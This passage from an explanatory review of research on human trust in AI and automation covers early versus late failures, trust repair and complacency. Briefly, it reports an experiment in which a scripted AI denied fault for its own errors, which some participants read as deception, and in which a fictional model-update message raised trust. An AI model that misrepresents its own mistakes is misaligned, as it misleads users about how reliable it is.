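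The same numbers would appear if half of the people learned everything and the other half learned nothing. Biswas and colleagues therefore use 0.949 to describe the reports that changed, and draw no firm conclusion from it about how people learn. Answers could also stay the same because people were tired or reluctant to adjust a slider after every round. Paying people for accurate estimates, or asking less often, might help separate these causes.

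Some of the people whose reports never changed do seem to have missed something. The feedback they saw was, on average, as surprising as the feedback others saw, but by the end of a task their estimates were about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for people whose reports changed at least once. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. They were also slightly less likely to change after a success than after an equally surprising failure, which again suggests that failures get more attention.

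The estimates were closely related to behaviour. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was likely to be right, and less often when they were confident in themselves. This agrees with Lee and Moray's rule about trust and self-confidence.

### From one task to the next

People also carried their beliefs into the next task, even though the assistant's accuracy there was quite different. For every 10 points higher a person's belief was at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the picture questions with a belief of 90% would therefore start the next task about 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task with a belief of 40%.

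Experience in one task probably affected expectations in the next. The order of the tasks was random, and the accuracy that people had just seen also predicted their next starting belief when the analysis left out their stated beliefs. General optimism about AI can't explain that, though some people may be optimistic throughout. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started each task about 8 points higher.

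Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants knew they were using the same assistant, and a system that does well at one task may well be good at others. How much should carry over depends on how well a system's performance on one task predicts its performance on another, which participants could not know. In this experiment, a belief based on the picture questions was a poor guide to the grammar task, where the assistant was wrong 70% of the time.

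Trust carrying over from one task to another matters more now that one assistant does many jobs. If an AI assistant writes the planner good letters to suppliers, she may expect its sales forecasts to be good too, before she has compared any with actual sales.

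## Does an early failure do more lasting damage than a late one?

Suppose the planner's software will make one very bad forecast this year. That forecast would lower her trust much more in the first week than in the fortieth, when she has 39 weeks of experience to weigh against it. But this drop need not last, because later successes can make up for an early failure. The idea that the first failure has a lasting influence on how people use a system is called the *first failure effect*. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes this effect as a strong anchor for later use. Some experiments support it, but others have found that late errors do more harm.

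### Experiments in which early errors did more damage

*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports the most direct evidence that early failures do more lasting damage, from two experiments with a predictive algorithm. A large error soon after people started using the algorithm substantially reduced their reliance on it, and the reduction persisted. A late error reduced reliance less, and only temporarily. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference.

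In another experiment, the damage from early errors did not last. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too.

Early errors may matter more to people who know the subject. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, labelled by a simulated classifier that got 19 right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, while others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year.

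Entomologists who saw the correct labels first began with high trust, which fell as the errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust, which rose only slightly during the long run of correct labels. Eleven of these 27 said they did not trust the classifier at all. One noticed that it had become much more accurate but still distrusted it because its earlier mistakes "were too scandalous". At the end, those who had seen the errors first gave lower estimates of the classifier's accuracy, although everyone had seen the same 40 labels.

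The order made no clear difference to people without training in entomology. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both conditions, probably because they couldn't recognise many of its errors. A bad first week may therefore put off an experienced planner more easily than a trainee who doesn't notice that the forecast is odd.

This was an extreme test, though, since it involved 21 errors in a row rather than one bad forecast. Low trust was also appropriate for a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. On a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order was not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

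In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021), Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues had 201 people do two housing searches in each of three sessions over a week. Only one of the 12 homes in each search met every requirement, and finding it earned 25p. People could look through the homes themselves or ask a system for a suggestion. The system was either right throughout a session or wrong throughout it, and eight groups covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions.

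People who had one good session and two bad ones reported more trust, averaged over all three, if the good session came first than if it came last. For people who had two good sessions, the order made no clear difference. When the system failed only in the first session, trust rose in the second and again in the third.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also recorded whether people used the system. The table combines the two searches in the final session, for the four groups whose final session was good:

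| Sessions 1, 2 and 3 | Asked for a suggestion in session 3 | Submitted it, of those who asked |
|---|---|---|
| good, good, good | 71% | 86% |
| good, bad, good | 58% | 82% |
| bad, good, good | 67% | 63% |
| bad, bad, good | 63% | 70% |

A bad first session did not stop people from asking for help later. Even in the group for which the system never worked, about 31% still asked in the final session. People who had a bad first session may have been less willing to submit what the system suggested, but the evidence for this is weak because only 14 to 19 people in each group asked for help during each search.

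### Systems that start badly and improve

An early failure may come from a version of the software that the supplier has since replaced. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied something similar in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Participants judged which of two colours was dominant in an image, with a recommendation from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% (no better than chance) to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

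Trust fell in both groups. According to an account from Dalhousie University, where the researchers work, trust in the improving aid kept falling even after the aid became perfect. In a second experiment, trust increased when the aid improved from 70% to 100%. A mediocre start may therefore be much easier to recover from than a useless one.

Participants did not learn whether their answers were right, so someone who decided early that the aid was useless might stop paying attention to it and miss the improvement. The laboratory's next two experiments only partly support this explanation.

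In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then decided whether to change their answer. They had no feedback. Their trust stayed about the same whether the aid improved or got worse. But when the aid disagreed with them, they became slightly more likely to switch to its answer as it improved, and slightly less likely as it got worse.

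They may not have noticed the improvement. When a good aid disagrees with someone, that person is usually wrong and may have been guessing. People who defer to an aid whenever they are unsure would therefore follow a good aid more often than a bad one, even without learning how reliable either one is.

In the other experiment, reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust again stayed about the same over time, but it was higher throughout among those who had started with the perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback prevented the fall in trust that Rittenberg and colleagues had seen. This is uncertain, because trust also stayed level in the 2024 experiment, in which nobody received feedback.

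In all three experiments, trust did not rise when the aid started at 50%, even if the aid was perfect by the end. The results differed on whether trust fell as a bad aid improved.

### Experiments in which late errors did more damage

In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters found that people rated an AI as more trustworthy when its errors came early than when they came late. Mesters had expected early errors to do more harm. In a simulated chemical plant, 197 people estimated how much of an image was orange, saw the AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. The AI was wrong in 10% of trials, either early or late. The timing made no significant difference to how much weight people gave its advice.

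The seriousness of the error can matter too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or one in between. The rest saw no errors.

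At the end, all participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.11 after an error in the first image and 3.01 after one in the last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the last image had a serious error, such as one that could have cost lives. This effect was clear only in the military setting. Even there, Freel and colleagues list significant differences between a serious late error and either minor errors or none, but not between a serious late error and an equally serious early one, the comparison that would best test the effect of timing.

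Wang, Lu and colleagues studied runs of consecutive errors by an automated system in a task with CAPTCHAs. The runs came early, in the middle or late, and one group saw none. The system's average reliability was the same for everyone. Trust was significantly lower after a late run than with no run. They attribute this to the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. But a difference between a late run and no run doesn't establish that a late run lowers trust more than an early one.

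*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found no effect of timing in a driving-simulator experiment with 40 people. During one 15-minute drive, a self-driving car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either near the beginning or towards the end. The researchers asked about trust eight times during the drive. Trust fell immediately after the failure and then fully recovered, and the timing did not change how far it fell. However, everyone had already completed a practice drive and two other drives with the automation, so even the "early" failure came after about half an hour of use. The experiment therefore did not test how people respond to a failure when they first use automation.

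### When researchers ask about trust

These results may conflict partly because researchers measured trust at different times. If they ask only at the end, a late error is still fresh, while people who saw an early error have had time to regain trust. If they average ratings from the whole session, an early error can lower many of the ratings, but a late one only the last few. Ebinger and colleagues used this argument to explain why two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions.

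An invented example shows how much the measure can affect the result. Two planners each use the software for ten weeks. It fails once for each of them, in week 1 for one and in week 10 for the other. Both start with a belief of 0.8 and report their belief every week. The table compares the results under two learning rules from the previous section. The Beta-Bernoulli model weights all weeks equally and has a starting strength of 10, while the delta rule gives more weight to recent weeks and has a learning rate of 0.1.

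| Learning rule | Measure | Failure in week 1 | Failure in week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Average of ten reports | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Equal weight | Last report | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| More weight on recent weeks | Average of ten reports | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| More weight on recent weeks | Last report | 0.89 | 0.83 |

A researcher who averaged the reports would conclude under either rule that early failures are worse. A researcher who looked only at the last report would find no difference under the first rule and would conclude under the second that late failures are worse. But the early failure does no lasting damage under either rule, because the planner who saw it ends with at least as much trust as the planner who saw the late one.

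In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2024), 53 participants watched six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a table. The robot succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Participants rated its competence in each video from 1 to 7, then rated its competence overall after a short memory game.

| When the failures came | Average rating after each video | Overall rating at the end |
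|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The average ratings after each video did not differ significantly, but the overall rating was much lower when the failures came last. Trust, which the researchers measured only at the end, followed the same pattern. A researcher with only the final ratings would think late failures had done far more damage. After each video, people rated only the one they had just seen, so those ratings don't show how trust built up over time. The experiment was also short, and nobody had to decide whether to keep using the robot.

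Much of the other evidence also fits the idea that the result depends on when people are asked about their trust. Freel and colleagues asked only at the end and found the lowest trust after a serious late error. Nourani's entomologists and the people in the housing study had lower average trust after a bad start, as both learning rules in the invented example would predict. However, recent memory cannot explain why the entomologists who saw the errors first also gave lower estimates of accuracy at the end, when the correct labels were fresher in their minds.

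The distinction between trust and reliance also helps explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues found that early errors reduced reliance more than late ones, Kahr and colleagues found a significant drop in reliance only after early errors, and Mesters found no difference. The evidence that late errors are worse comes instead from ratings of trust or competence, and a worker may rate a system lower after a recent mistake but keep using it.

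A fair comparison would follow people for the same number of uses after an early failure and after a late one. If a session ends soon after the late failure, nobody can tell whether the failure's effect would have lasted.

### People who stop using a tool stop seeing its successes

The order of successes and failures does not affect a rational learner's final belief, provided that the system has not changed and the learner sees all the results. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, only the numbers of successes and failures matter. If a learner starts with a belief of 0.8 and a strength of 10, nine successes and one failure raise the belief to 17/20 = 0.85, whichever week the failure occurs. An early failure can do lasting damage only if something prevents later successes from making up for it.

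The most likely reason early failures do more lasting damage is that people who stop using a tool no longer see it succeed. Denrell and March (2001) called the general pattern the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. People repeat what has worked for them and avoid what has not, so they soon find out if a good start led them to overestimate something, but not if a bad start led them to underestimate it. This creates a bias against new and risky options that at first look worse than they are.

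Suppose the planner starts with a belief of 0.8 and a strength of 10, and thinks her own forecasts are right in 74% of weeks. She therefore uses the software as long as her belief in it is at least 0.74. A failure in the first week lowers her belief to 0.727, as before, so she stops using it. If the software instead succeeds in the first week and fails in the second, her belief rises to 0.818 and then falls to 9 / 12 = 0.75, so she keeps using it.

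If she had continued after the first-week failure and seen a success in the second week, her belief would also have been 9 / 12 = 0.75. The order matters only because she stopped before she could see that success.

Suppose that 100 planners follow this rule, with software that is right in 80% of weeks. On average, 20 will stop using it after the first week, and 41 will have stopped by the end of the tenth. If all 100 had continued to see the results even after they stopped using the software, only about 12 would have a belief below 0.74 after ten weeks, so most of those who stopped did so because of when the failures happened to come.

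Each of these planners uses whichever forecast she thinks is better that week, without misremembering anything or overreacting to a failure. If she makes a mistake, it is ignoring the value of information. Another week with the software might waste a few crates of yoghurt, but it could show her that she was wrong to give it up, which would benefit her for years.

Slow learners are less likely to give up a good tool after an early failure. If the planner changed her belief only half as much as the model predicts, as the average person did in the experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, her belief would drop to about 0.76 after a first-week failure and she would keep using the software. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to continue with new and risky options. But slow learners also take longer to give up bad tools.

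Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed mathematically that the bias appears even if a bad start only makes people use something less, rather than stop completely. Suppose the benefit of a tool averages zero but varies from one use to the next with a standard deviation of 1. People try it twice, then use it ten more times if their average result is positive, but only once more if it is negative.

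If a person's first two results average +1, their expected final average is 2 / 12 = 0.17, because ten more results dilute the lucky start. If the first two average −1, it is −2 / 3 = −0.67, because only one more result follows. Across everyone, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of people end up with a negative one. If a bad start led to five more uses instead of one, the expected final average would be only −0.03 by Denrell's formula.

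People would be helped only partly by allowing for how little evidence they have. Denrell found that Bayesian learners, who do this correctly, have no bias on average. But under standard assumptions, most of them still underestimate the tool if a bad start makes them use it less, while a smaller number overestimate it by enough to balance the average.

The hot stove effect may also explain why control mattered in Kim and colleagues' experiments. People who can partly rely on a prediction have less reason to ignore it altogether after an error, so they may continue to notice when it is right. The results don't show whether this is the reason.

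In both Kahr's and Mesters's experiments, participants saw the advice on every case even if they had lost trust in it. The hot stove effect was therefore weak or absent, which may be why Kahr's participants recovered quickly and Mesters found no lasting difference in reliance. A worker who can close the software may react differently.

There is some evidence that failures do lasting damage at work, but it doesn't address when the failure happens. In a logistics field experiment, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025, *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*) found that workers relied less on an algorithm after it temporarily failed, and that their reliance did not fully recover once it worked normally again. Some of this drop in reliance may have been useful caution, because the failure could lead workers who had relied heavily on the algorithm to put more effort into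 evaluating and improving its recommendations.

### What changes if workers see the results anyway

If the planner still sees the software's forecasts next to actual sales after she stops using it, an early failure should do much less damage. After a failure in week 1, her belief is 0.727 and she makes her own forecast for week 2. If the software's forecast for week 2 turns out to be right, her belief rises to 0.75 and she starts using it again in week 3. If the software is right 80% of the time, there is an 80% chance that the early failure leads her to skip only one week.

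This works only if she pays attention to the results. Holland and Neyedli's participants learned the correct answer after every trial, yet those who started with a bad aid still trusted it less after it became perfect. They had to compare each answer with the aid's recommendation themselves, and the aid improved gradually over hundreds of trials. A running total of its recent successes might have made the improvement easier to notice, but the researchers did not test this.

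None of these experiments directly tested whether seeing a tool's results prevents lasting damage. Researchers could test this by letting people stop using a tool after an early failure, then showing its later results to half of those who stopped. If both halves stayed away equally often, a lack of information could not be the main reason people stayed away.

The planner can check a sales forecast against actual sales even if she didn't use it, as long as the product doesn't sell out. Generative AI often produces nothing for her to check unless she uses it. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. Their trust dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later, but they saw all 17 remaining answers. If the planner stops using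 an AI assistant after it writes one bad letter to a supplier, she will have no more of its letters to judge.

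## What restores trust after a failure?

Suppose the planner's software makes a very bad forecast, and she goes back to making her own. Her employer could let her adjust the software's numbers, give her more practice with it, show her that it is improving, or ask the supplier to apologise. Researchers have tested versions of all four.

Restoring her trust helps only if the software is right more often than she is. If she is right in 74% of weeks and the software in 80%, going back to it means about three fewer bad orders in 50 weeks. If the software is right in only 60% of weeks, going back means seven more bad orders.

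### Letting people adjust the output

The remedy with the best evidence is to let people change the algorithm's answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Everyone was told beforehand that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned more for more accurate predictions. Before starting, they chose whether to use the model's predictions or their own. Some of them had to accept all the model's predictions unchanged if they chose it, while others could adjust them within limits.

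| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's predictions | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | None | 32% |
| University laboratory | 10 of the 20, by any amount | 73% |
| University laboratory | All 20, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | All, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | All, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | All, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

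People wanted some control over the predictions, but the amount hardly mattered, and they didn't use all they had. On average, those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5.0, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

Having some control over predictions seems to make people more willing to commit to any imperfect adviser, human or machine. In a further experiment with 2,014 participants, the chance to adjust predictions by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%.

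Participants in the experiments in the table had only read about the model's average error, so those results don't show that control gets people to use a model again after they have seen it fail. A third experiment, with 818 people, comes closer to testing this. Everyone made ten predictions by a method the researchers assigned, learned their average error and earnings, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been free to adjust the model's predictions, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept them.

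More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way, despite having seen its errors. But everyone could choose a version that allowed adjustments, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have rejected the model if that version hadn't been available. The people who had to accept the model's predictions also made none of their own in the first round, so they had no bad results to lower their self-confidence.

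Adjustment has a cost in accuracy if it is unlimited. In the second round, the average errors were:

- 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged
- 17.9 for people who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles
- 20.3 for people who could adjust it freely
- 24.5 for people who used only their own predictions

People had chosen these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in skill. But free adjustment also did worse than the unchanged model in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random.

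A rough calculation with these errors shows that letting people adjust the model can reduce the average error, even though their adjustments make the model less accurate. If 32% of people used the model unchanged and the rest relied on themselves, the average error would be 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5. If everyone used the model but adjusted it freely, the average error would be 20.3. Free adjustment stops reducing the average error once about two thirds of people would use the model unchanged. With adjustments limited to 10 percentiles, the average error would be 19.5 if 76% of people used the model and the rest relied on themselves.

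A tight limit on changes is a bad idea when workers have important information that the software lacks. If the school next door has closed and the planner needs to cut an order from 60 crates to 35, a two-crate limit prevents her from making that change.

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the experiment and again found that people used an algorithm more when they could change its output. Letting them influence its input increased use much less. The planner may care more about being able to change 60 crates to 55 than about choosing which past sales the software uses.

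Being able to adjust an algorithm's output doesn't help people recognise a bad algorithm, though. When Tse and colleagues let students enter any number after seeing an algorithm's forecast, those without practice relied on the bad algorithm about as much as on the good one. An employer who makes software adjustable will probably get more people to use it, even if the software is bad.

### Practice with feedback

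People also use an algorithm more as they see its results next to their own, even if it often fails. In the 40-round share-price experiment by Filiz and colleagues, 143 German students earned 50 cents for each correct prediction, whether they made it themselves or left it to the algorithm. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time. Guesses were right only about half the time. Students could match the algorithm by working through a formula with a pocket calculator, but only five consistently did so.

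Students relied on the algorithm more over time, even though it was wrong in about 12 of the 40 rounds. They left 25% of predictions to it in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last five. Almost all of the increase came in the first half of the experiment.

After each round, the students saw what they had earned so far and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm. Even those who had avoided the algorithm could see that it was doing better than they were. People usually lose this information when they stop using a tool.

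The experiment had no group without feedback, so some of the increase could be due to students getting tired of making predictions. The remedy was also incomplete. In the last five rounds, 49% of decisions still went against the algorithm, even though students had by then seen many times that this was costing them money.

Learning this way cost students money. Each guess earned a student 10 cents less on average than using the algorithm (0.2 × 50 cents), and the average student made about 22 predictions without it. If these were all guesses, the average student lost about €2 of the €14 they could have expected to earn by always using the algorithm.

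For the planner, 40 rounds would take 40 weeks, and mistakes would mean spoiled yoghurt. She could instead practise on last year's sales in one afternoon, making her own forecast for each week before seeing the software's forecast and the true figure. This would be a fair test only if the supplier hadn't used the same weeks to build the software.

### Showing that the system improves

An adviser's improvement can make up for its past mistakes. In an online experiment, 452 people forecast how many calls a call centre would get on a particular day. They made eight practice forecasts, then a final one that affected their pay. They could revise the final forecast after seeing advice from either "prediction software" or an "industry expert". Some people also saw the adviser's forecasts during practice. For some of them, the adviser's accuracy stayed about the same, while for others its error fell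 from 12% to less than 5%. The table shows the average weight people gave to the advice on the final forecast.

| Adviser's record during practice | Software | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| About equally accurate throughout | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Improving | 0.64 | 0.55 |

People gave the improving software more weight than the steady software, although the improving software had a larger average error during practice (6.3% against 5.5%). The human expert did not benefit from improving in the same way. This counts against the explanation that people simply paid most attention to the later rounds, when the improving software was more accurate than the steady software. The result fits the idea that people expect humans to learn from mistakes but need to see proof that software can.

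This experiment also gives some evidence that people penalise a machine more than a person for identical mistakes, though most similar experiments have not found this. People who saw a steady record gave the software's advice a weight of 0.40 and the human's 0.64, but the evidence for this difference was weak (p < .1).

*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) examined the same remedy in seven preregistered studies, whose plans were recorded in advance. According to The Living Library's summary, people trusted an algorithm more, and became more likely to prefer its predictions to a human's, after a clear demonstration that it could learn from past mistakes.

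In experiments with 905 people, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, found that the preference for humans over AI was smaller when both had improved over time than when both had been consistently good. This held for law, logistics and sales, and for tattoo design, a creative task.

A system can show improvement only if it was worse before, and someone has to deal with its early mistakes. If the planner's software starts with an error of 12%, her shop will have some bad weeks while the software learns. A supplier might avoid this by testing the software on old data first and showing her how its accuracy changed.

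Labeling software as "learning" takes little work, and the label alone was enough to increase use in *Preventing algorithm aversion*. But anyone can apply that label to software that never improves, so the planner should ask for monthly accuracy figures.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested whether an AI can restore trust by apologising or promising to do better. With the AI's help, half of the 300 participants classified shapes and half classified animals. The AI was right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

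Before the last ten trials, participants saw either no message or one in which the AI apologised, denied being at fault, promised to do better, or announced a technical update to its model. After the last trial, they rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated difference in trust from the group that saw no message, adjusted for participants' earlier trust.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
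|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The bad phase had lowered average trust by about 0.7 points in both tasks, so the effect of the update message was large. The apology did clearly better than the denial, but there is only weak evidence that it did better than no message. Some participants thought the AI's regret was genuine, while others pointed out that an AI has no feelings. People who saw the denial had just watched the AI get common shapes and animals wrong, and some concluded that it was trying to deceive them.

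News of an update, unlike a promise, gives the planner a reason to discount the AI's past mistakes. If the supplier really has replaced the model, the old one's mistakes and successes are both weak evidence about the new one, so she should go back to roughly the trust she started with. Participants who read about the update ended with more trust than they had reported after the first phase, although the AI was no more accurate than it had been then.

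The researchers had scripted all the AI's answers, so the update was fictional. Accuracy did improve after every message, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have kept believing in the update if it hadn't. Pareek and colleagues also compared the messages by how much people said they trusted the AI, which may not match how often they followed its answers.

An explanation of what went wrong can help or hurt trust, depending on its content. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues sent 44 students on two simulated military missions with a human or robot guide who was supposed to detect explosives. On each mission, a harmless explosion went off a few metres ahead. The guide later explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had knowingly chosen the faster route to save time. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence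 (acting in the student's interest) and integrity (such as honesty).

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Faster route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Faster route | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
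| Faster route | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of the guide's ability recovered only partly, because the weak sensor excused its intentions but not its lack of skill. The students gave these last ratings before learning whether the guide's next instruction was safe, so they had little evidence that it could now do the job. After learning that the guide had put speed ahead of their safety, they thought it cared about them even less than they had thought just after the explosion. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and the robot.

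All the students heard an explanation on each mission, so time alone may account for some of the recovery. But the results suggest that honesty will not always restore trust. If the planner learns that her shelves were empty because someone set the software to avoid waste above all else, she has good reason to trust it less. Changing the setting would help her more than explaining it.

Confidence scores and similar features may restore little trust beyond what a good record restores. In the trivia experiment from *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, one group saw how confident the language model was in its answers, another read an explanation of what it could do, and a third could give it feedback and had some control. After the model's early mistake, trust recovered at the same rate in all three groups. With only 68 participants, the experiment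 could have missed modest differences, and it had no comparison group without these features.

Trust in this experiment recovered along a logarithmic curve, which has the form

trust = a + b × ln(n)

where n is the number of right answers since the mistake, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of n adds the same amount of trust. The second right answer therefore adds as much as the third and fourth together, or the fifth to the eighth together. People's ratings of how reliable each answer was recovered much faster than their trust in the model. They could see that an answer about trivia was right and still worry about the next one.

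### Why good performance does most of the work

Trust also recovered in several experiments on early and late errors in which participants simply saw the system work well again. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, restoring a belief of p₀ after one failure takes p₀ / (1 − p₀) successes, because a failure moves belief that many times as far as a success. A planner who believed her software was right 80% of the time therefore needs 4 good weeks, and one who believed it was right 90% of the time needs 9. How firmly she held her earlier belief doesn't matter, because a firm belief falls less after a failure but also rises less after each success. If she counts a failure 2.5 times as heavily as a success, she needs 2.5 times as many good weeks.

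How long trust takes to recover depends on how often a worker uses the system. Someone who asks an AI assistant 20 questions a day could see nine good answers in a morning, while a planner who orders once a week would wait two months for as many. Good software may also fail again in the meantime. If it is right in 80% of weeks, it has only a 41% chance of being right in all of the next four.

Control and explanations may be most useful during this wait. They can give the planner a reason to keep using the software while evidence of its accuracy accumulates, though they can't provide that evidence themselves.

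If she has stopped using the software, she sees none of this evidence unless her employer keeps it running in the background and shows her its forecasts. This carries little risk, since she can still order whatever she likes.

It is harder to help people who see a system's answers but can't tell whether they are right. Pareek and colleagues studied this by mixing common animals such as cats with obscure ones such as the markhor, a wild goat, and common shapes with invented ones. Participants never learned the correct answers. On the unfamiliar items, they correctly accepted or rejected the AI's answer only half the time, no better than chance.

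People used the AI's answers about familiar items to judge whether to trust it on unfamiliar ones. If it had just got a familiar item right, the odds that they would accept its answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. Someone who would otherwise accept half of its answers about unfamiliar items would then accept about 62%.

This is a sensible rule if the system is about equally good at both kinds of task, but AI can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose the planner's AI assistant writes her letters to suppliers and also answers questions about food-labelling law, which she doesn't know. After it gets a legal question wrong, a month of good letters may restore her trust in its legal answers without giving her much reason to think they are now right. She would learn more by asking someone who knows the law to check a few of those answers.

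## When does continued use produce too much trust?

A long run of good results can lead workers to trust a system more than they should. Suppose the planner at first checks every letter her AI assistant drafts against her own records of prices and delivery dates. After 30 letters without a mistake, she checks only the totals, and after 60 she sends the letters unread. If the assistant then gets a price wrong, she will count that letter as another success unless the supplier complains.

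*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes a loop that could produce too much trust. Correct advice raises trust, and people who trust a system more put less effort into checking it. Skipping a check usually does no harm, because the advice is usually right, so the next check seems even less worth the effort. In a second, opposing loop, people who notice a failure lose trust and go back to checking, but this happens less often when the system is more reliable.

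Complacency is nearly the reverse of the hot stove effect, because people who stop checking a tool no longer see its errors. Researchers also describe a related habit, *automation bias*, in which people rely on a system's advice instead of looking at the evidence themselves.

### A wrong diagnosis after a run of right ones

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested these ideas in Berlin with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve or sensor failed, an automated aid named the fault. Students could open tank levels and flow readings to verify the diagnosis before ordering a repair. They had hours of training, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it.

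In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then got one wrong. While it was correct, students opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they still opened 93.5% of the necessary ones, which looks more like efficiency than neglect. Yet 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

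Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers contradicted the aid, but those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. They had apparently looked at the numbers without taking them in, which an employer would not have detected by counting clicks.

The second experiment, with 88 students, varied how many correct diagnoses came before the critical error and whether students had already seen the aid fail once.

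| Earlier failure | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One, at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One early failure by the aid cut the share of students who later followed its wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. Students who had seen the failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4% against 92.0%). Their trust ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high throughout. An early failure can end use for good when people are free to drop a tool, but these students had to keep working with the aid.

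The results in the table fit the first loop poorly. If each success makes people a little less careful, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, but if anything fewer did. However, the groups were small, and students may already have come to rely on the aid during practice, when it was always right. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years at work, while their experiment took hours. For now, the Berlin results are better evidence that people who have never seen a system fail are unprepared when it does than they are for the first loop. The 2010 conference paper reports on the same 88 students, so it adds no independent support.

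### Experts and people with other work to do

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it. Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once. They attribute this to people shifting their attention from the task a machine seems to be handling to the tasks they must do themselves.

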